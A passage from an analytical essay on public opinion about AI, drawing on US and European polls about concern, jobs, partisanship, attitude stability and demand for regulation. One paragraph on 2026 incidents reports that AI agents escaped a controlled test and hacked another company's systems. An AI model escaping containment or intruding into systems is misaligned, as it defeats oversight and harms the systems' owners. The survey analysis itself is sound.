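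The model fits American opinion after 2023 poorly. AI spread through offices, schools and search engines, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited stayed level. Opinion on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, fits it better because the distance is physical. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI*, cites a Politico poll in which 41% of adults would oppose a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January 2026. But many opponents have practical reasons, which they can hold without having changed their minds about AI. Of those who opposed a data centre in their community, 72% told Quinnipiac University in March that electricity costs were part of the reason, and 64% chose water use.

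Gnambs and Appel also expect people to accept robots more readily after using them. The two ideas are hard to refute together, because researchers can attribute a fall in approval to nearness and a rise to familiarity. To test the combination, they would have to specify in advance when one effect should outweigh the other.

### Personal experience

People who have used robots or AI tend to view them more favourably than others in the same survey, from the Aibo enthusiasts of 2007 to today's weekly users of AI. But opinion has not improved as use has spread, which it should have done if using AI makes people like it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac University's polls, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

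Pew's surveys also give no sign that wider use improved opinion. In 2024, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web (2026). In 2026, 16% expected a positive effect on society, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), although chatbot use had grown by almost half. The two questions may have been worded differently, but a large improvement would probably still have been visible.

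Experience could have an effect and still not show up in these totals. Suppose that using a chatbot made a person 30 percentage points more likely to expect good from AI. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, so this would have added only about 5 points (0.30 × 16) to the national figure, an increase that a few months of bad news could have cancelled out.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a panel survey, followed 114 people for more than a year. They said they were becoming more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened, perhaps because it had become ordinary to them. But the sample was small, and without a comparison group of non-users, the survey cannot separate the effect of using AI from that of other events during the period.

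*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that illustrators, whose work image generators can imitate, wrote more positively about AI in general after they first mentioned generative AI. But they may not have used the tools they mentioned, and illustrators who hated the technology may have posted about it elsewhere or not at all.

Wilkins concludes the opposite, that the more people learn about AI, the less they want it. He relies on Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), in which the share of Americans who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. These two increases are weak evidence for his conclusion, especially since Gallup had found attitudes improving until 2025.

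In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 44% of the first group were also excited about AI, compared with 12% of the second. People who say they know more seem to have stronger feelings of both kinds, which does not support the simple explanation that knowledge turns people against AI.

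### ChatGPT and the jump of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Concern was still at its earlier level in Pew's survey that December, so the release caused no immediate jump. Concern rose sometime in the following months.

McClain and Park's figures by age show that young adults' attitudes did not change the most, even though young adults were the most likely to use ChatGPT. This suggests that using ChatGPT was not what made people worried.

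| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which suggests a cause that reached people whether or not they used the chatbot. Answers to Pew's question about how often people interact with AI support this. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026), a statistical paper that reuses Pew's data, reports that the average answer was almost the same in August 2024 as in December 2022, although concern had risen by 13 points. People do not always notice when they are using AI, but they would have noticed starting to talk to a chatbot every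 day.

Greater awareness of AI does not fit the timing of the jump in concern very well. Pew also asks how much people have heard or read about AI, on a scale from 1 (a lot) to 3 (nothing at all). The average was 1.88 in December 2022, 1.86 in May 2023 and 1.66 in August 2024, so most of the growth in awareness came after May 2023, possibly after concern had already jumped.

The content of what people heard about AI may have affected their attitudes more than the amount. In March 2023, prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May researchers and company heads warned that AI could cause human extinction. These warnings would probably have received much less attention without ChatGPT, so they may be part of its effect rather than a separate cause.

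Opinion changed at about the same time elsewhere. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a new sample of similar size in summer 2023, using the same questionnaire. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share wanting humans alone to make decisions rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven kinds of decision covered. In Britain, fear that AI threatens human survival also rose sharply in 2023, and the yearly Ipsos survey found a sudden change across many countries between 2022 and 2023.

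This shared timing makes a purely American cause unlikely, but it does not rule out other international causes. For example, Russia invaded Ukraine twelve days after the first Swiss survey ended, and people who had become gloomier about the world might have been less willing to accept AI. ChatGPT reached these countries at the same time, so none of them shows what would have happened without it. ChatGPT is still the most likely cause of the jump, mainly through the public debate it started.

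Part of the reaction may have worn off. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose again. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed over the same period. Both results can be right, because someone may decide that AI has done less harm than they expected and still feel more concerned than excited.

The plateau in Pew's national figure also hides large, opposite changes among age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A single cause that affected everyone alike could not have produced both changes.

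### News coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied 30 years of *New York Times* articles, more than 3 million in total. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about the future of AI and mark any specific hopes and fears it raised.

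AI coverage grew sharply from late 2009. From 1986 to 2016, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control more than tripled from the 1980s, and worries about ethics and jobs became more common in the later years.

The figures for particular fears are less reliable than those for overall tone. The collection had only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, and Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on concerns about military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs counted did not express the concern.

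Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion because no other collection of texts went back as far. They assumed that coverage and opinion move together, so their study cannot show whether coverage changes opinion. The two may not have moved together in Europe. Opinion of robots there worsened between 2012 and 2017, but *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) lists several studies that found AI news positive or ambivalent and none that found it particularly negative. However, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites one that found an increasingly critical tone in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*.

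Gnambs and Appel suggest that news features and documentaries about robots replacing workers may have made people less comfortable with robots at work after 2014. This could explain why comfort with robots at work fell so much while comfort with robotic surgery did not fall. Newspaper coverage of AI could be positive in general and still include many stories about threatened jobs. But Gnambs and Appel did not measure coverage, so their explanation is a guess.

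News coverage of AI became more negative around the time of the American jump. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study in which Sanguinetti and Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found more coverage of AI and more negative headlines after the launch. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that regional newspapers drove the increase in the study's "AI anxiety index". In Switzerland, where acceptance fell, Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of the news had tripled.

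Editors also respond to what their readers already worry about, so opinion and coverage may have influenced each other. Worry probably didn't simply spread from early ChatGPT users. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises studies that found mostly positive or neutral Twitter posts about ChatGPT in the months after its release. The people posting were hardly typical of the public, though, and many of those who told Pew they were concerned probably knew of ChatGPT only from the news.

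The effect of news may differ from person to person. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews research that found people who understood AI less were more susceptible to negative coverage. It also cites a finding that following AI news can raise both trust and fear. If so, more coverage would make some people more worried and others more hopeful, and national survey results would understate the influence of news.

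### Jobs

Europeans became much less comfortable with robots beside them at work between 2012 and 2017, but fear of losing work doesn't seem to explain why. The share who thought robots steal people's jobs barely changed over the same period.

Gnambs and Appel expected blue-collar workers, whose jobs they considered most at risk, to view robots less favourably than office workers did. They did, but the difference was small, and it was larger for driverless cars (d = 0.16) and robot surgery (d = 0.11) than for robots at work (d = 0.08). If fear of being replaced were the main reason, the difference should have been largest for robots at work. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people in countries with higher unemployment viewed robots slightly more favourably.

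Chatbots threaten office work more than manual work, but the evidence is mixed on whether this has made American office workers the more worried group. In March 2026, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, however, college graduates were both the heaviest users of AI and the most worried about it taking jobs, according to da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. The early Twitter study found that people in occupations more exposed to AI wrote more positively about generative AI. Some of them may have expected it to help them before they saw it as competition.

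Few people have lost work to AI so far. The Next Web reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs on a single day in April 2026, citing their investment in AI, and that technology companies had cut more than 96,000 jobs that year. Even if all of those jobs were in the United States, they would be less than 0.1% of the country's jobs. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres is also not necessarily replacing those workers with AI.

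The April 2026 job cuts came too late to explain the largest increase in pessimism about jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Earlier layoffs may have contributed, since people can worry about layoffs they only read about.

Quinnipiac also found that the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, more than chance is likely to explain in samples of about 800 workers. YouGov found no such rise when it asked about losing a job, hours or pay. The two pollsters used different questions and sampling methods, but neither difference clearly explains why only Quinnipiac found such a rise.

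Young adults provide the best evidence that fear for jobs affects opinion of AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest rise of any age group. Many people this age were looking for a first job or soon would be.

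People can become more pessimistic about jobs without becoming more concerned about AI overall. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56% to 47%. Some people in this age group may have expected to retire before AI could affect their own work.

### Party politics

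Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more worried. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center and Roser. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the gap of about 15 points that Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported for that year.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
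| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | about 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2021 and 2023, so party politics does not explain the jump. It may explain why Republicans then became less concerned and Democrats more concerned. These two changes nearly cancelled out in the national figure.

The most obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025. If people worry less about a powerful technology when their own party governs, Republicans should have become less worried and Democrats more worried. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI did rise among Republicans and fall among Democrats. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the EU.

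The Washington Times (2026) also connects the division to the new administration, which favoured deregulation and rapid AI development. It cites an Axios Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The Democratic figure is surprisingly high, given that Pew's surveys showed Democrats becoming more concerned. People may misremember their earlier opinions, so repeated surveys are preferable to asking people how their views have changed.

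The timing does not prove that the change of president caused the fall in Republican concern. Concern fell at some point between the summer of 2023 and June 2025, and part of the fall may have come before the election. The party figures would also move if worried Republicans became Democrats, even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Gallup's figures on business do not fit the explanation. Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group, while their party held the presidency.

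Party differences also cannot explain the change among young adults. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. Young adults' concern rose by 13 points, but it would have risen by only about 3 even if two thirds of them leaned Democratic and they had all moved in line with their party.

Most Democrats and Republicans worry about AI and differ mainly in how much, so the size of the gap between them depends on how strong a feeling the poll measures. Pew found a gap of 7 points in June 2026. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points, but 49% and 28% were very concerned, a gap of 21 points.

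### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years above 10%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight, so if the incidents and warnings failed to change opinion, widespread unawareness of the debate was not the reason.

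Quinnipiac University polls found that 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If the September poll had the same 3.3-point margin of error as the March poll, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The incidents are therefore unlikely to have raised this share by much, unless something else lowered it at the same time.

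The earlier rise from 44% to 55% ended months before the incidents, so they cannot have caused it. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. More of the change may have come from undecided people forming an opinion than from optimists changing theirs.

Other polls found at most small changes. In Reuters' poll with Ipsos, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, the rise could easily be chance. The "new high" in the headline was the highest result in a series that had begun only in March. In July, before the September warnings, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% thought it was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most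 Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Different pollsters ran these two surveys, but the results show no sign of a large jump.

Yet YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid rise in concern, based on a survey in mid-September. Quinnipiac's figure stayed level, but both results can be true because YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, while Quinnipiac asked about its effects on daily life. Someone who reads that AI agents hacked a company may decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought without expecting it to do much harm in their own life.

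Like Pew's question on concern and excitement, Quinnipiac's cannot detect growing alarm among people who were already negative. More than half the public was negative in March, so the poll could have missed much of any reaction to the incidents.

A rise within one political group is also harder to see in a national total. In YouGov's September survey, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's polls also show that between 2023 and 2026, fear that AI would end humanity grew among liberals but not among conservatives. Some of that growth may have come before the incidents, so it is unclear how much of it they caused.

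Worry also increased in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared in the same week as a series of public warnings. A survey taken that soon after alarming news records people's first reaction, and some may feel calmer a few weeks later. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require asking the same people the same question shortly before the news, shortly after it and some months later.

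## How stable these attitudes are

Polls taken just after the warnings of September 2026 recorded some new alarm, and whether it lasts depends on how firmly people hold their views. An attitude can be stable in any one of four ways without being stable in the others. The share of the population that holds it can stay the same from year to year. The same individuals can go on holding it. People can give the same answer when a pollster words the question differently. And they can keep their view after hearing an argument against it.

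### Steady percentages and changed minds

Suppose a pollster finds that 500 of 1,000 people are concerned about AI. Over the next year, 150 of those 500 stop being concerned and 150 of the other 500 become concerned. A second survey of the same people again finds 500 concerned, although 300 people have changed their minds.

Survey totals give very little information about how many people switched, because those who become concerned offset those who stop. Pew Research Center found 50% of Americans more concerned than excited in 2025 and 52% in 2026. In a fixed group of 1,000 people, that rise could mean that only 20 changed their minds, or that 980 did, with 500 becoming concerned and 480 stopping. The true number is almost certainly much nearer 20, but the two percentages aren't enough to determine how near.

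An average can stay the same while the share of people giving each answer changes. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* gives the average answer to Pew's question as 2.272 in November 2021 and 2.274 in August 2024, but the more-concerned share rose from 37% to 51% between those dates. The averages fit a coding of 1 for "more excited", 2 for "more concerned" and 3 for "equally both". The shares answering 1 and 3 each fell by about 7 points, so their effects on the average cancelled out.

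American support for developing AI looked steady before ChatGPT. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that ran for 82 weeks between 2020 and 2022, in which the average answer never fell below the midpoint between opposing and supporting. In later daily surveys of 8,551 people, support fell at different rates among Democrats and Republicans.

### Whether there is an opinion to measure

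The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers do not express an opinion. He studied the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the predictions should have become less accurate over time. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views and the rest answered as if at random. He called the latter group's answers non-attitudes, meaning opinions that people make up on the spot because someone asks.

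Converse's model gives a rough way to estimate how many people are guessing. People who guess at random between two sides will switch half the time, so if everyone else is perfectly consistent, the share of guessers is twice the share of people who switch. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that people who answered the same questions ten days apart crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases. By this estimate, about 16% of the answers would be guesses. The questions were apparently not about AI, on which people may have less developed views.

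In 1992 John Zaller, another political scientist, argued that people have many considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about AI, six worrying and four hopeful, and answers from the first one she thinks of. She will say she is concerned 60% of the time, and her answers in two interviews will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Her answers change almost as often as those of Converse's coin-tossers, but they come from real thoughts, and she leans towards worry. If nine of the ten thoughts were worrying, her answers would differ only 18% of the time.

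Zaller's account suits AI because so many people have both hopeful and worried thoughts about it. Ipsos found in 2026 that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common across 32 countries, and that people increasingly felt both. The account also explains how a week of alarming headlines can briefly change poll results, since the news brings people's worries to mind.

Some opinions about AI seem not to be well thought out. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. In it, 66% predicted that AI would reduce the number of jobs. When people were asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting work, 37% wrote something pessimistic, while 30% didn't know or gave an answer that couldn't be classified. The written question also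 covered pay and the quality of jobs, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But many of the people who predicted job losses probably had no worked-out view behind their prediction.

The main reply to Converse is that survey questions are poor instruments. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague wording makes even people with settled views answer differently on different days. If the errors on the two days are unrelated, and the question is equally reliable both times, then:

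observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. If the true correlation between people's attitudes in two years is 0.9 and the reliability is 0.6 in both, the researcher sees a correlation of 0.54 and may wrongly conclude that many people changed their minds. Asking several questions on the same subject and averaging the answers reduces this error, because the errors in individual answers partly cancel.

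Errors also cancel across people, so a national percentage can be informative even if individuals waver. But guessing pulls the result towards an even split. Suppose 70% of people have real views on a yes/no question and 80% of them are in favour, while the other 30% of people guess at random. The poll will find 71% in favour (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). If support among those with real views then fell by 10 points, the poll would correctly show a fall, but of only 7 points.

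Mistakes that many people share do not cancel out, however large the sample. Battiston and colleagues asked people how the language models behind chatbots work, offering three answers and a chance of a small payment for being right. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the third expected if everyone had guessed. Many people must therefore have had a definite but wrong idea, such as that the models copy the human brain.

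### The same people, asked again

Few researchers have surveyed the same people about AI more than once, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) explains that the AIMS survey excludes people who took part in an earlier wave, so it cannot show which people changed their minds.

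In spring 2021, researchers asked a sample of Finns how much they agreed with 20 statements about AI, and 827 of them answered again a year later. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average score for positive attitudes fell from 4.20 to 4.15, and for negative attitudes from 3.80 to 3.74. Neither change was statistically significant.

Individuals moved much more. For positive attitudes, the scores varied around each person's own two-year average with a standard deviation of 0.43. With only two scores per person, the change from one year to the next has a standard deviation of about twice that, or 0.86. The standard deviation across people was 1.15, which implies this correlation between the two years:

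r = 1 − 0.86² / (2 × 1.15²) ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives about 0.66 for negative attitudes. Most people kept roughly the same rank, but if the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that about 24% of people switched between the more positive and less positive halves of the sample. The average changed by only a twentieth of a point.

Some of that movement is measurement error. The positive statements had a reliability of about 0.92, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.78 and lowers the share who crossed to about 22%. The correction is probably too small, because this kind of reliability measures how consistently people answered the statements on one day and doesn't account for passing moods. A third of the original sample dropped out, and those who stayed may have had firmer views than those who left.

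*A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) follows 1,226 Finns from 2021 to 2024, with the second wave ending half a year before ChatGPT's release. It covers attitudes toward twelve uses of AI, including medicine, recruitment, dating and political decisions. People's views of AI tended to improve when they came to feel more connected to others through technology. Random guesses would not produce this pattern, so some of the changes were probably real.

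People in another Finnish panel changed their minds in the same direction. Researchers asked 830 workers four times between autumn 2019 and spring 2021 how comfortable they would be with a robot as work equipment and as a colleague. After the pandemic began, comfort rose by 0.33 points for equipment and 0.29 for a colleague, on a scale from 1 to 7. The same people answered each time, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the rise. Robots may have looked more attractive when human colleagues could pass on an infection.

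Attitudes to AI may be stable partly because they depend on existing political trust. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the EU, were more positive and less negative about AI. If people judge AI partly by how much they trust those in charge, their views should change slowly as long as that trust also changes slowly.

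Panels can also show false changes when people drop out. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, describes an American panel that shrank from 1,007 people to 514 over six waves between September 2024 and July 2025. The share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. The same rise would have appeared if nobody had started using AI, but 60% of users and only 23% of non-users had stayed in the panel. The data are public, so other researchers could separate adoption from dropout by tracking AI use among the 514 who remained.

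WorkAI, an ongoing panel study of workers in Finland, extends into the period of AI agents. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 1,437 workers, 68% of its original sample, for the fourth time.

### How far arguments move opinion

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether political arguments change what people want from government. They showed randomly chosen respondents a statement by an invented politician, who promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of lost jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. In a control group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

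| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

These effects are modest even though respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, which required closer reading than most people give a politician's speech. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, so it weakened existing opinions instead of hardening them. That is unusual for a political message and suggests that views on AI and jobs had not yet become part of people's political identity.

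About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could have missed a difference of less than about 5 points, but the optimistic and pessimistic groups had originally differed by 9 points, so most of that gap must have closed. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government came between the two surveys and may have distracted respondents from the message. Zaller's account predicts that the effect would fade even without such events, because people soon stop thinking first of a statement they read once.

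Warnings about catastrophe can also change people's views of AI, at least for a few minutes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people still thought more likely than a catastrophe.

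In the third experiment, the effect was 0.25 points on a five-point scale and 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, where each point covers less than half as much of the range. Only the five-point result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. So even in an experiment, the answer scale affects whether an argument appears to work. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded, as the effect on intervention did.

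A much larger change followed a public talk and discussion at Harvard University. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees had chosen to come and started with a median estimate of 50%, so they were not typical of the public. The study also had no comparison group, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

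The people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings did not significantly change the beliefs of people with a background in machine learning. Both results fit Zaller's account. If someone has two worrying thoughts and two hopeful ones, one new reason to worry raises the worrying share from 50% to 60%. If she has twenty of each, it raises the share only to 51%. But familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because an evening's discussion is also a stronger influence than a short text.

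*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk had the least potential in every demographic group.

Explaining what AI is can also change how people think about it. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% of participants said their understanding had changed by the end of the test. The two best definitions made participants more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to describe it as conscious. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which factual information had longer-lasting effects than political messages like theirs. A long discussion among citizens might have a more lasting effect than either.

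### Which attitudes are firmest

Broad concern about AI looks stable on most of the tests. Total concern in the United States has been level since 2023, and negative views outnumber positive ones in all five polls that Roser compared, although the size of the negative share varies. The Finnish panel suggests that most people keep roughly the same general attitude over a year, while a sizeable minority change theirs. But concern jumped within months in 2023, so a few level years do not guarantee that it will stay level after another shock.

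Distrust of AI companies looks about as steady in the national figures. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in them was the same in 2024 and 2026, and a differently worded poll also found that a large majority distrusted them. The wording affects how strongly people say they distrust the companies much more than whether they distrust them. The parties moved apart while the total stayed the same, so some people must have changed either their minds or their party. None of the panels above shows how often people change their minds about trusting AI companies.

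Views on particular uses are easier to change. About half of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in both 2013 and 2026, yet support for developing them was 14 points higher when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had done so first. That is twice the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, though Gallup changed the situation people were judging, whereas the statement was an argument about the same situation. The wish for a human to make the final decision seems firmer than views on any one machine, since majorities expressed it about weapons, scans and medical care in response to quite differently worded questions. But it has not been tested in cases where human control would leave the respondent worse off.

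The evidence on stability is weakest for judgements of responsibility. The experiments on blame showed different people different accidents, and the extra blame for a human driver varied widely even within one set of studies. Research on other moral choices gives some idea of how much an individual's answers might vary. In the larger of two small studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 52 people judged the same scenarios repeatedly. Most gave the same answer more than 90% of the time overall, but on the controversial scenarios some were consistent only 50% of the time. Few people have had to decide who is to blame for an AI agent's mistake, so their answers to that question are unlikely to be more consistent.

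## Whether public opinion can guide AI policy

Most Americans and Europeans want AI regulated, and many want a human to make the final decision in matters such as war and medicine. An argument for turning such wishes into law needs four premises:

1. Democratic governments should respond to what citizens want.
2. Surveys reveal what citizens want.
3. Citizens go on wanting it for long enough to legislate.
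4. What they want is specific enough to choose between policies.

Polls can settle which policy a government adopts only if all four conditions hold. If only the first three hold, polls can still show which aims matter most to the public.

### Whether governments should follow majorities

Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. His argument seems to apply to AI policy because few people understand the technology, as Battiston and colleagues found when they asked people how chatbots work.

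But many questions in AI policy are not technical. An engineer can estimate how many tumours a program will miss, but she has no special authority to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable in exchange for shorter waiting lists. Patients have at least as good a claim to decide that. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, similarly argues that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it and understand the reasons for it.

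Ignorance does not seem to explain the demand for regulation either. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly.

Experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. In a Pew Research Center report from 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, but preferred regulation by governments more strongly. A government that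 followed the experts would probably make much the same decision about whether to regulate AI at all as one that followed the public.

A more serious objection is that majorities may disregard minorities. Most people might accept a police face-recognition system whose mistakes fall mainly on one ethnic group. A survey counts everyone equally, however much the policy affects them. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that women in Germany and the United States cared more than men about moderating AI to improve safety and reduce bias, and linked this to women's greater exposure to online harassment. An average for the whole population would hide that difference. The usual reply is that courts and constitutional rights limit what any majority can do, so governments can respond to the public without doing everything it wants.

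Those rights offer less protection to people abroad. A decision in Washington about American AI companies affects Brazilians, who cannot vote in American elections. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. The people who most wanted international rules therefore lived outside the two leading AI powers, and a poll of Americans would not include them.

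### What people say they want

Polls from different political camps agree that most Americans want more regulation of AI, which suggests that the sponsors' politics are not producing these majorities. Navigator Research, a polling project run by Democratic pollsters, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, including 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 62% of frequent AI users. Rasmussen Reports, whose results tend to favour Republicans, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two thirds of voters supported government regulation.

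The exact level of support depends on the question. Quinnipiac University found in September that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. But "guardrails" could mean many different policies, and few people would call them unimportant.

Estimates of how many people want AI to develop more slowly also vary. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a poll of registered voters that month, only half said so (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop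 developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

These results range from 50% to 77%, so no single figure reliably measures how many people want slower development. Quinnipiac's total is probably high partly because its poll offered two cautious answers, while AP-NORC's offered only one. But even the lowest figure is far above the 8% in the AP-NORC poll who thought AI was developing too slowly.

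### When the question names a cost

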